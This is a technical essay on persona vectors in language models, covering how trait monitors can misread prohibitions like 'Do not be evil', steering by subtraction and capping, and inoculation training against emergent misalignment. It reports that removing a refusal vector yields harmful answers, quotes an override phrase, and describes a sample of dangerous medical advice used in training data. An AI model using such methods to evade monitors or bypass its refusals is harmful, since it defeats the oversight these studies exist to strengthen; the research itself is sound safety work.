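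*Neural Transparency* (2025) varied how much of a trait the system prompt requested and compared the requested levels with the vector readings. Its vectors came from 400 replies by Llama 3.2 3B to opposed prompts written by Claude Haiku 3.5, with a model from another company as the judge. The relation between requested levels and readings was weak for hallucination. One reason could be that a model invents facts mainly when it lacks the answer, and a system prompt can't supply the answer.

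A strong correlation with behaviour would not show that a monitor handles negation. If the test prompts run from "You are kind" to "You are extremely evil", the prompts that mention evil are also the ones that produce it, so a vector that responded only to the mention would still correlate well with behaviour. Separating the two requires some prompts that mention evil without producing it, such as prohibitions that the model obeys.

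*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures traits by projection, using positive, negative and neutral prompts. Its theory assumes that adding a persona vector brings the trait score close to its maximum. In Perin and colleagues' tests, the sycophancy vector in Qwen brought the score near the maximum, but the evil vectors fell far short. The theory may therefore not apply to every trait that has a vector.

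### A worked example

Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, one for how strongly the text mentions evil and one for how strongly the model expresses it. The prompt "Be evil" produces high values on both. "Do not be evil" mentions evil just as much, but the model follows the instruction and expresses slightly less evil than usual. "Be kind" doesn't mention evil, and the model expresses even less of it.

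Subtracting "Do not be evil" from "Be evil" gives

(5, 4) − (5, −1) = (0, 5),

which contains only expression. Subtracting "Be kind" gives

(5, 4) − (0, −2) = (5, 6),

which contains nearly as much mention as expression. The table shows the reading for each prompt on both vectors.

| Prompt | Activation (mentioned, expressed) | Reading on (0, 5) | Reading on (5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be evil | (5, 4) | 4.0 | 6.3 |
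| Do not be evil | (5, −1) | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| Be kind | (0, −2) | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The reading of 2.4 comes from (5 × 5 + (−1) × 6) / √61, or 19 divided by about 7.8. A text that neither mentions nor expresses evil would have a reading of 0, so prohibiting evil moves the reading towards evil. A developer who set an alarm halfway between the readings for "Be kind" and "Be evil" would have a threshold of 2.37, and "Do not be evil" would set it off.

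The same vector ranks "Be evil" and "Be kind" in the right order and separates them widely, so a developer who tested it only on prompts like those used to create it would see nothing wrong.

The contrast with "Do not be evil" has a weakness of its own, because it works only as well as the model follows the prohibition. If the model partly ignores the "not" and expresses evil at 2 instead of −1, the difference shrinks from (0, 5) to (0, 2). It still points in the right direction, but real differences also contain noise. Suppose the noise adds 1 in some unrelated direction. This tilts the longer vector by 11 degrees and the shorter one by 27. In this example, then, negation failure makes the vector less accurate but does not mix in the mention of evil. (If the model ignored the "not" completely, only noise would be left.)

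Mixing the two contrasts would not solve the problem. The average of "Do not be evil" and "Be kind" is (2.5, −1.5), and subtracting it from "Be evil" gives (2.5, 5.5). On that vector, "Do not be evil" still has a positive reading of about 1.2.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and "mentions evil" may not correspond to the same direction in every grammatical context. Zhou and colleagues could detect the "not" at the negated word by layer 4, so the activations for the word "evil" probably differ between the two prompts from the early layers on. The example shows how the error could arise but doesn't measure its size in any actual model.

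### What replies and judges can correct

The example builds the vector from the activations of the prompts, but the recipe averages over replies, which should reduce the error considerably. A model told to be evil might advise someone to ruin a colleague's reputation without using the word "evil", and a model told to be kind might simply give good advice. Suppose the mention coordinate for evil replies is 1 instead of 5. Evil minus kind is then (1, 4) − (0, −2) = (1, 6), and the reading for the prompt "Do not be evil" falls from 2.4 to −0.2. If the vector's expression component is 6, this reading has the right sign as long as the mention component is below 1.2.

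Measuring the trait from the reply instead of the prompt also helps. If a reply to "Do not be evil" has coordinates (1, −1), its projection onto (1, 6) is −0.8. But the developer can then no longer predict the trait before the model writes the reply.

Averaging over replies doesn't fully remove the prompt's influence. Perin and colleagues record the activations while the model processes the prompt and the reply together, so attention can carry information from the prompt to every token of the reply. This route may be concentrated in a few attention heads. *Steering at the Source* identified a few heads in Qwen 2.5 7B whose output aligned with the persona vectors. When a system prompt asked for a trait, setting these heads to zero sharply reduced the trait score, while removing random heads did not. Nobody has checked whether the same heads also carry the fact that the prompt mentioned the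 trait. One could test how much the prompt contributes by running the same replies through the model again without the system prompt and comparing the vectors.

The judge's scores are used to remove replies that express the trait despite an instruction not to. If one in ten replies to "Do not be evil" were as evil as the replies to "Be evil", average expression of evil in the negative set would rise from −1 to −0.5. Removing replies that score 50 or more brings it back to −1. This filter doesn't remove replies that only mention the trait, because the judge's template limits it to considering whether the reply exhibits the trait. "I would never suggest anything evil, cruel or harmful" should score close to 0 and stay in the negative set, even though it names evil. Clear refusals may be an exception, since the judge labels them as refusals instead of giving a number, and a filter that requires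 a number would leave them out.

Wu and Henriksson's filter may be stricter. They keep a reply only if it scores at least 50 for "trait manifestation", which for the negative prompts presumably means showing the opposite trait. Such a filter would exclude neutral replies and make the negative set more uniformly kind, but it would also move the contrast further from evil versus "not evil" towards evil versus "kind".

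### A truth direction that ignored "not"

No study seems to have compared a persona vector's readings on "Be evil", "Do not be evil" and "Be kind". *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses the phrase "persona negation" for a vector with a negative coefficient, not for a prompt containing "not". The closest evidence comes from directions that researchers use to read whether a statement is true.

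The nearly perfect probes in *Represented but misread* had negated statements in their training data. The study also trained probes only on simple statements that a city is in a country, then tested them on statements that a city is *not* in a country. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, these probes did worse than chance.

The study reports the result as d′, a measure of how well a score separates two groups. A d′ of 0 means no separation, and a negative value means that the score tends to put the groups in the wrong order. On negated statements, d′ was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. At these values, the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one only about 18% of the time for OLMo 2 and 16% for Apertus.

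The probes had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together. Simple statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" are true exactly when they do. Adding "not" reverses the truth of both statements but leaves the pairing unchanged. A vector for evil could go wrong in the same way if the prompts used to build it mention evil exactly when they ask for it.

Finetuning on example dialogues improved the results. The same kind of probe, trained on simple statements from the finetuned models, reached +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus, or about 69% and 98% of pairs in the right order. Researchers usually extract persona vectors from models that have had such training, so the base-model results may overstate the problem. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* is an exception, since it extracts vectors from base models. Even after finetuning, when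 OLMo 2 answered questions about negated statements well (d′ of 3.36), a direction learned without negations still got almost a third of the pairs wrong.

The comparison with traits is loose, because a statement's truth depends on a single sentence, whereas evil is a property of a whole reply. The probes were also classifiers trained on the last token of the prompt, whereas persona vectors are differences between average activations over replies. But the last prompt token is also a natural place to use a persona vector to predict a trait in the reply, so monitoring prompts is closer to this experiment than monitoring replies.

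A monitor's reading could also depend on which tokens of the prompt it uses. *Represented but misread* copied activations from the finetuned model into the base model to find where finetuning had repaired the answers. In OLMo 2, copying the layer 12 activations of only the statement's tokens produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying the activations of the statement's tokens never produced more than 23%, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement. In both models, the improvement came from these later tokens from about the middle of the network upwards. Averaging over all the words of "Do not be evil" may therefore give a different reading from using the last token before the reply, and the better choice may depend on the model and the layer.

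The probes that included negated statements also suggest a remedy. The models represented the truth of these statements, but the simple probes failed because nothing in their training data separated truth from pairing. Persona vectors could similarly benefit from prompts that separate mentioning a trait from expressing it, such as prohibitions, neutral discussions of the trait, and positive prompts that describe the trait without naming it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* already uses prompts of the last kind. The proportions matter, since making half the set prohibitions was not enough in the worked example.

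### Why good steering doesn't guarantee a good reading

Researchers often check a persona vector by adding it to a model's activations and seeing whether the trait increases. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this test cannot show that a vector is the model's own direction for the trait, because many different vectors have the same effect on behaviour.

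Their proof uses a linear approximation. For a small push αv at one layer, the logits change by about αJv, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each activation coordinate on each logit. Suppose there is a direction v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, so that moving along it has no effect on the output. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

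Suppose that, in the worked example, the mention coordinate at the chosen layer has no effect on what the model writes. The vectors (0, 5) and (5, 5) then steer identically, but the reading for "Do not be evil" is −1 on (0, 5) and +2.8 on (5, 5). A steering test would pass both vectors, although only (0, 5) gives the right reading for monitoring.

The proof holds only for small pushes, but steering often uses large ones. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect after one prompt may have some effect after another. Large models may have few directions with exactly zero effect, though probably many with a very small effect.

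Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. For each trait they made a vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random direction at right angles to it. The resulting trait scores differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and they count anything under 0.2 as negligible. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the random direction had a length of 1, while the formula leaves the trait vector at its natural length. If that length is much greater than 1, adding the random direction barely changes the vector.

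They also compared each vector with one from a different method, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors had nearly the same effect even though they pointed in partly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.54.

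That result could mean very different vectors steer equally well, or that neither vector did much. The direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so the method could equally have returned the reverse vector, which should push the trait the other way. So a near match with the original vector would be surprising if the effects were large. Comparing the steered replies with unsteered ones would show which explanation is right. Kelkar and colleagues did include unsteered models, and the drop in sycophancy from their role vectors on Gemma makes the general claim more plausible.

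Non-identifiability also limits what tests of prompt wording can show. *PERSONA* (2026) had several language models write the opposed prompts and used the resulting vectors to steer Llama 3 8B. Average scores on a personality benchmark ranged only from 8.93 to 9.60, so the choice of prompt writer made little difference to steering. But the vectors may still have contained different amounts of mention, which a steering benchmark could fail to detect.

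Researchers who have a vector can detect the problem more easily than the term "non-identifiable" implies, because they can also look at activations. They can take prompts that forbid evil, discuss it neutrally or ask for it, project the activations onto the vector, and have a judge rate the replies. They can then check whether the projections track the judge's ratings or the mentions of evil. In the worked example, the single prompt "Do not be evil" is enough to distinguish (0, 5) from (5, 5).

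## Subtracting a trait vector compared with forbidding the trait

The prompt "Do not flatter the user" has to mention flattery to forbid it, and the model may ignore the "not". Subtracting a flattery vector seems to avoid both problems, because the prompt doesn't have to mention flattery and the subtraction is exact.

This advantage applies only while the model is running, because researchers usually create the vector using prompts that name or describe the trait. Exact arithmetic also doesn't guarantee the intended result. Lowering a number inside the model by 3 changes it relative to where it started, so the model may still flatter when the goal is no flattery.

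### Subtraction, removal and capping

Let v be a trait vector of length 1, so that h · v is the projection of the activation h on it. *Subtraction* takes away a fixed amount:

h' = h − αv, with α > 0.

*Removal* deletes whatever component h has along v:

h' = h − (h · v)v.

*Capping* changes h only if its projection exceeds a limit τ, and then lowers it to that limit:

h' = h − max(h · v − τ, 0)v.

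Suppose v represents flattery, neutral text has a projection of 0, α is 3, and τ is 1. The table shows the projection of four possible replies to a weak poem before and after each operation.

| Reply | Before | Subtraction | Removal | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it a masterpiece | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Praises one good line | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Counts the stanzas | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Points out a flaw | −2 | −5 | 0 | −2 |

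Subtraction leaves the most flattering reply slightly flattering and pushes the neutral one well past neutral, perhaps into harshness. Raising α to 4 would fix the first row but make the others worse. Removal and capping can't overshoot here, because removal always ends at 0 and capping never lowers a projection below τ. But removal deletes the negative component of the reply that points out a flaw, which moves that reply towards flattery. Capping doesn't change that reply, but it allows a little flattery.

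*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a removal formula that deletes only positive components. This is the same as capping with τ = 0, and in the example it would leave the critical reply at −2.

These results depend on 0 being neutral, which the usual recipe for persona vectors doesn't guarantee. If neutral replies had an average projection of 2, removal would push them two points past neutral, and a cap of 1 would push them one point past it. A developer could instead measure the neutral average m and move every projection to that value:

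h' = h + (m − h · v)v.

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula of this kind to make models follow formatting instructions. The target value is the average projection on prompts that contain the instruction.

Subtracting a trait vector too strongly can also make a model's text less coherent. In *Steering at the Source*, this happened to replies from Qwen 2.5 7B, although coherence fell earlier and more steeply when the experimenters amplified a trait.

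### What subtraction adds

Write a₊ for the average activation of the replies with the trait and a₋ for that of the contrast replies. Subtracting a persona vector then gives

h − α(a₊ − a₋) = h − αa₊ + αa₋.

The last term adds the contrast replies. If they were kind, subtracting the evil vector adds kindness, whether or not anyone wanted it.

Suppose someone makes a vector for misleading sales talk by contrasting a car salesman, who presents every fault as a feature, with an honest mechanic. The salesman is probably also more excitable and opinionated. Subtracting the vector might then produce dry, literal reports even when a user asks for a lively review.

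Subtracting a vector can also leave in place what its two contrasting prompts share. A vector made from "A script will check your answer" minus "A person will read your answer" captures little of the idea of being graded, because both prompts involve an evaluator. Subtracting it pushes the model towards a human evaluator, and any tone the model associates with one, but not towards no evaluation.

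Trait vectors can also overlap with each other. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues that found such overlap among steering directions for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, subtracting 4 units of one also lowers the projection on the other by 2. Removal and capping have the same side effect, in proportion to how much they change the activation.

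### Subtracting personality from the weights

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tested subtraction on all of the Big Five, but in a model's weights instead of its activations. They finetuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on conversations that showed a high or low level of one trait, with 10,000 examples for each of the ten conditions. If θ stands for the original weights and θ_p for the finetuned ones, the personality vector is

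φ_p = θ_p − θ.

Subtracting the trait vector φ_p from the original model's weights θ gives θ − φ_p. Combining weights like this is called *model merging*. It changes the weights themselves instead of the activations while the model runs.

Sun and colleagues then interviewed the models with questions based on a standard personality questionnaire. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human raters. The last row of the table shows the models finetuned on low-trait conversations, with nothing subtracted.

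| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |
| Finetuned on low-trait conversations | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

Subtracting the high-trait vectors lowered all five scores. In Sun and colleagues' table, subtracting the low-trait vectors also left all five scores below those of the original model, although they write that it raised them. The scores should have risen if subtracting a vector reliably produced the opposite trait.

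After subtraction, the model's answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", even though the interview prompt told it to imagine being a real person. These disclaimers may explain the result, because they show neither extraversion nor neuroticism and the judge would probably give them a low score for any trait. Sun and colleagues also found that the ten vectors overlap, with cosine similarities above 0.3. They argue that each vector contains general conversational patterns as well as a trait, and that subtraction removes both.

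We can roughly estimate the effect of the shared part if we assume that each high-trait vector is a shared part plus a trait part, that each low-trait vector is the same shared part minus the trait part, and that their effects on the score add up. For extraversion, subtracting the high-trait vector lowered the score by 1.45, and subtracting the low-trait vector lowered it by 0.05. Losing the shared part then lowers the score by the average of these, 0.75, and losing the trait part lowers it by half their difference, 0.70. Averaged over all five traits, the shared part accounts for a drop of about 1.0 and the trait part for about 0.45. On these assumptions, roughly 70% of the drop from subtracting a high-trait vector came from the shared part rather than the particular trait.

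Sun and colleagues suggest that subtraction also weakened the model's general ability to hold a natural conversation. They infer this from the disclaimers, because they report instruction-following scores only for models with vectors added.

Adding a vector for the opposite trait gives different results from subtracting the trait vector. Finetuning on disagreeable conversations, which is the same as adding the low-agreeableness vector at full strength, lowered agreeableness to 1.33, compared with 2.60 for subtracting the high-agreeableness vector. For neuroticism, subtraction lowered the score more. Adding the opposite vector can also miss a neutral target. When Sun and colleagues doubled the low-agreeableness vector, the model became hostile and told the user that it would "discard you like the trash you are".

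### Which traits a vector can move

Subtracting a trait requires a vector that affects it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* audited 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b by adding a persona vector for each at increasing strength. It sorted the traits into three groups by their judge score without steering and their gain at the highest strength, both averaged across layers:

- A *natural* trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points.
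- A *steerable* trait scores below 70 without steering and gains at least 10, with a rising trend in at least one layer.
- An *intractable* trait scores below 70 and gains at most 10, or the recipe fails to produce a usable vector.

In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable, not counting evil, for which the recipe produced no vector. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on traits the models don't normally show, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

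The audit only added vectors, so it doesn't show which traits subtraction can remove. A natural trait that starts at 92 can gain at most 8 points, so the audit is least informative about the natural group, where subtraction would have the most to remove. When an unmodified model already scores 0 for evil, as in Perin and colleagues' tests, subtraction has nothing to remove, and any change it causes must be a side effect.

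Naming a trait can also cause trouble before any subtraction, as it did with evil in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write evil replies when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there was nothing to contrast with the good replies. The auditors instead made the vector from a public version of the model that someone had finetuned to be less scrupulous. Adding it to the original model raised the evil score to about 62 at best, with very wide variation. The model still refused at times, rejecting harmful content in its written reasoning. A developer might therefore need a vector from a less safe model to subtract evil from a safer one, though the auditors did not try the subtraction.

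Whether steering can match a prompt also depends on the kind of characteristic targeted. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared average trait scores from added vectors and from prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering did about as well as prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for prompts) and misaligned behaviour (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1) and on persona archetypes (67.1 against 88.7). A prompt can name a politician and so make use of what the model has learned about them, but a single vector apparently can't supply a whole identity. Removing an identity might be easier than adding one, but these scores cover only added vectors.

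Even for traits that steer well, the right strength depends on the task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Formal tone and bullet points, which affect a whole reply, were among the easiest styles to steer, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors that worked on short questions had much less effect when the models wrote summaries or emails, although the vector for tweet style had more effect. If this also holds for subtraction, a value of α that removes flattery from advice could be too weak for an email or too strong for a review.

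Removing several traits at once could be even harder. In Subbiah and colleagues' tests, every method of combining vectors weakened the styles as the number of vectors grew. The 53-trait audit tested 171 pairs of persona vectors on Qwen, adding both vectors in each pair at full strength. In 40 pairs, each trait scored more than 20 points lower than with its own vector alone, and both traits were steerable in all 40. Neither study tested subtracting several vectors at once.

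### Capping along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* provides the best evidence on capping and an example of subtraction that produced new characters. The axis is a vector that points towards a chatbot's default character. The researchers computed it by taking a model's average activation when it replied as usual and subtracting its average activation when it replied in character, using roles such as bard, hermit and ghost.

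They then steered Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B away from the default assistant while a system prompt assigned an ordinary role, such as lawyer or debugger. Without steering, Qwen playing a debugger said it was a language model named Qwen. With moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman characters equally often. With the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose. Subtracting the assistant thus produced other characters rather than a model with no character. This fits the formula, because the contrast set consisted entirely of characters.

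To prevent such shifts, the researchers set a limit on the projection. Because the axis points towards a desirable character, the limit is a floor instead of a ceiling:

h' = h − min(h · v − τ, 0)v.

The formula raises the projection to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. The researchers measured projections in 912,000 replies by the default assistant and other characters, and set τ at the 25th percentile, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. They had to apply the limit at several layers at once to get a useful effect, perhaps because later layers can undo a change made at a single layer. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

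The main test used 1,100 prompts that asked the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without intervention, the three models gave harmful replies to between 65% and 89% of them. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. A rate of 80% would fall to about 32%, which is still far above the 0.5% to 4.5% measured when the models were asked the same kind of questions without an assigned character. The researchers chose the settings after comparing many on these same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

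According to the paper, replacing min with max in the same formula would put a ceiling on an unwanted trait, but the paper's tests concern the floor. The floor also can't replace a ban on harmful characters, because the axis measures distance from the assistant, not harm. When prompts assigned the model the role of an angel or a demon, its activations were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful replies later in the conversation. The floor would restrain both characters, while the instruction "Do not play harmful characters" would exclude only the demon, if the model followed it.

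### Activations that no prompt produces

Subtracting a trait vector may not predict the effect of forbidding the trait in a prompt. A model might become candid when a developer subtracts a sycophancy vector but not when it is told "Do not be sycophantic", even if it processes the "not" correctly. One reason for doubt is a proof by Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, that under realistic assumptions a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching an activation that the unsteered model computes from any prompt. The mapping from prompts to activations is therefore not *surjective*, meaning that it doesn't reach every point in its target space.

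Their argument starts from the fact that all possible prompts could be listed, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are scattered points in a continuous space with gaps between them, so a vector chosen at random has no chance of moving one exactly onto another.

Persona vectors aren't random, however, because they come from the same model's activations. If a researcher makes a vector by subtracting a kind prompt's activation b from an evil prompt's activation a, adding that vector to b gives exactly a, which the evil prompt produces without steering. This may be why the theorem about vectors made from averages requires at least two prompts on each side. With that condition, an exact match again has zero probability, given that training starts from random weights. Another theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the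 activations almost certainly differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether a prompt could reproduce steered activations in three models with about a billion weights or fewer. They steered the models by removing a vector for refusing harmful requests or adding an evil vector. Their search algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the recorded activation. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually returned the original prompt, which led to an ordinary reply.

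An exact match is a strict requirement, because two activations that differ only in the tenth decimal place count as different, although they would almost always lead to the same text. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to an exact match. Their experiments also show that a prompt can produce similar behaviour through different activations. When they put 32 or 64 examples of harmful questions with answers into the prompt, Llama 3.2 1B began to answer harmful questions itself, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

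A developer's success with a vector may not predict success with text. Mishra and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 3 8B in 93% of cases by making its reply start with the word "Here", and in 99% by removing the refusal vector. In a version of the model specially trained to resist attacks on its activations, starting the reply with "Here" had no effect, but removing the vector still produced harmful answers in 91% of cases. By the same reasoning, a model could become candid when a developer subtracts its sycophancy vector but still flatter users however the developer words a prohibition.

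Capping is less open to this objection because it leaves the activations as the prompt produced them unless a projection exceeds the limit.

### Prohibitions and vectors on the same task

Wu and colleagues compared suppression by prompt with suppression by vector, but for concepts such as "terms related to apple trees" rather than traits. They trained their vectors on pairs of replies to the same request, one ordinary and one that includes the concept. Training favours the reply with the concept when the program adds the vector, and the ordinary reply when it deletes the positive component along the vector. Their vectors are therefore trained for removal, unlike persona vectors made from averages.

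In tests on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, these vectors were better than earlier ones at introducing a concept, but still not as good as prompting. For suppression, their main advantage was that they continued to work against prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions, while prohibitions written in the prompt often failed. Subtraction has this advantage because a user can write "Ignore the previous instructions" but can't change an operation that the program carries out at every token, though this wouldn't help if the subtraction removed the wrong thing.

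Stolfo and colleagues combined written instructions with steering in four models, the largest with 9 billion weights. They made each vector by subtracting the activation for a request from the activation for the same request with an instruction added. On instructions about format, such as answering in lowercase, models complied about 10% of the time with neither the instruction nor the vector, about 30% with the vector alone, and 60% to 90% with the written instruction alone. Adding the vector to the written instruction noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models.

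In tests of bans on particular words, subtracting the vector for *including* a word also made that word less common, whether or not a written instruction said to leave it out. Subtraction can therefore help even when a prohibition is already present.

Subtracting the vector for including a word may have a different effect from adding the vector for excluding it. In the previous section's coordinates (mentioned, expressed), an instruction to include a word might shift the activation by (5, 4), and an instruction to exclude it by (5, −1). Adding the exclusion vector would lower expression by 1 but raise mention by 5, which could prompt the model to use the word. Subtracting the inclusion vector would lower mention by 5 and expression by 4.

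Combining subtraction with a prohibition can work better than the prohibition alone even if the two effects don't add up. Suppose a word appears in 60% of replies with neither intervention, 30% with only the prohibition, and 40% with only subtraction. If the reductions of 30 and 20 points added up, the word would appear in 10% of replies with both. If the prohibition still halved the rate and subtraction still cut it by a third, the word would appear in 20%. A rate of 28% would still be lower than with either alone, but subtraction would have lowered it by only 2 points beyond the prohibition's effect.

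For traits, no study seems to have measured all four conditions on the same questions. The judge in such an experiment would have to check for overcorrection and also score general coherence. Otherwise, replies full of disclaimers, like those in Sun and colleagues' interviews, would count as successes.

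## Training on behaviour labelled forbidden, and its effect on the model's character

Negation neglect also affects behaviour. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues finetuned a model on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, and that it adopted the misbehaviour nearly as often as a model trained on the same examples without labels. Penman's summary gives no rates, so the size of the gap is unclear. Penman's own experiments don't clarify this, because they tested the Goggles only on false claims.

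The finding matters for developers who train a model's character with examples of what not to do. Penman notes that documents meant to shape a model's values often have to include behaviour that the model should recognise but not imitate. To discourage flattery, for example, a developer might write a thousand conversations in which an assistant calls a weak poem a masterpiece, each with a notice that such replies are forbidden. A human trainee would learn what to avoid, but as with false claims, the training objective doesn't determine what the model does without the notice, and conversations with real users don't include one.

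### A label that asks for the behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* labels bad examples as requested rather than forbidden. During training, a system prompt tells the model to show the trait, as in "Flatter the user", and the developer removes the prompt afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained this way showed the trait much less than models trained on the same examples without the prompt. The effect was selective. When every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters, adding "You always speak in Spanish" produced a model that answered in English but still in capitals.

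Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The arithmetic of next-token training shows how this could work. If the model gives the next token of a training text a probability p, the loss for that token is −log p, and its derivative with respect to the token's logit is

p − 1.

Training therefore pushes the logit up with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a model would call a weak poem a "masterpiece" with a probability of 0.05. Training on that word then pushes with a strength of 0.95. After "Flatter the user", the probability might be 0.8 and the push only 0.2. After "Do not flatter the user", it might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. So a prohibition that the model understands perfectly could leave training with slightly more to change than no label at all. (The wording matters here. "The next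 reply breaks the rules" also condemns flattery, but it may make a flattering reply easier to predict.)

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods when a prompt could not bring out the trait, for instance because safety training made the model refuse to write hate speech. Riché's team replaced the prompt with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained to show only the unwanted trait. The developer keeps the adapter attached and frozen while training another set of weights on data that mix wanted and unwanted traits, then discards the adapter. With the adapter attached, the model predicted the training data better from the start, as it should if the adapter already supplies the trait. The adapters worked well in all three tests where prompting failed.

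Inoculation ties a trait to the inoculation prompt, and sometimes to similar prompts, without erasing the trait. Riché and colleagues found that prompts could bring the trait back if they negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. A developer who adds a prohibition as a second safeguard might therefore trigger the trait. For example, a model trained with "Flatter the user" might start flattering when given "Do not flatter the user", although it would have behaved well with no instruction. With the basic version of the adapter, such prompts brought the trait back far less often.

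### Quarantine tokens

A prompt made of ordinary words will always resemble other prompts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by adding an invented word, the *quarantine token*, to a model's vocabulary and teaching the model that misbehaviour belongs in the mode this token names. Developers could then train on data that mix useful and harmful content when they can't separate the two.

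Most of the experiments used the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, and had three stages:

1. In *midtraining*, which comes between a model's training on general text and its training as an assistant, the model read 300 million tokens of generated documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it. It also read 300 million tokens of its earlier training text.
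2. The model learned to act as an assistant from 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which contained the token.
3. The model trained on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. Here, the system prompt always contained the token.

In one midtraining document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights. The assistant, in quarantine mode, recommends rest, ice and ibuprofen. In a note, a researcher explains that the reply plays down signs of a heart attack, and that outside this mode the assistant would have sent the user to emergency care.

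O'Brien's team then tested the model without the token. They asked it new questions of the kind that had drawn dangerous advice, and ran six broader tests for behaviour such as deception and stating harmful goals. The broader tests check for *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

One control skipped the special midtraining but used the same system prompts in the last stage, with the token's name written as ordinary text. It misbehaved in 49% of replies to the advice questions and 41% on the broader tests. With midtraining on several kinds of misbehaviour, the rates were 21% and 17%. A marker in the system prompt was therefore not enough to confine the behaviour unless the model had already learned what the marker meant.

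The behaviour that the documents ascribed to an AI in quarantine mode mattered less than one might expect. In other versions of the documents, the AI steers every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaves as well as it does outside the mode. Midtraining on these versions lowered misalignment by an average of 9 points on the advice questions and 13 on the broader tests, compared with about 32 and 20 points for the documents about misbehaviour. So perhaps two-thirds of the benefit on the broader tests did not require documents in which an AI misbehaves.

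An ordinary inoculation prompt did better than the token on the advice questions and about equally well on the broader tests. The token also failed to limit the misbehaviour strictly to prompts that contained it. The table shows how often the midtrained model misbehaved under four system prompts without the token.

| System prompt | Advice questions | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| You are an AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
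| … in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| … in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| … in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

The English word "quarantine" alone brought dangerous advice back to the control's level. With the token itself in the prompt, the model misbehaved about as much as the control given the same prompt, so the training had hidden the behaviour without removing it.

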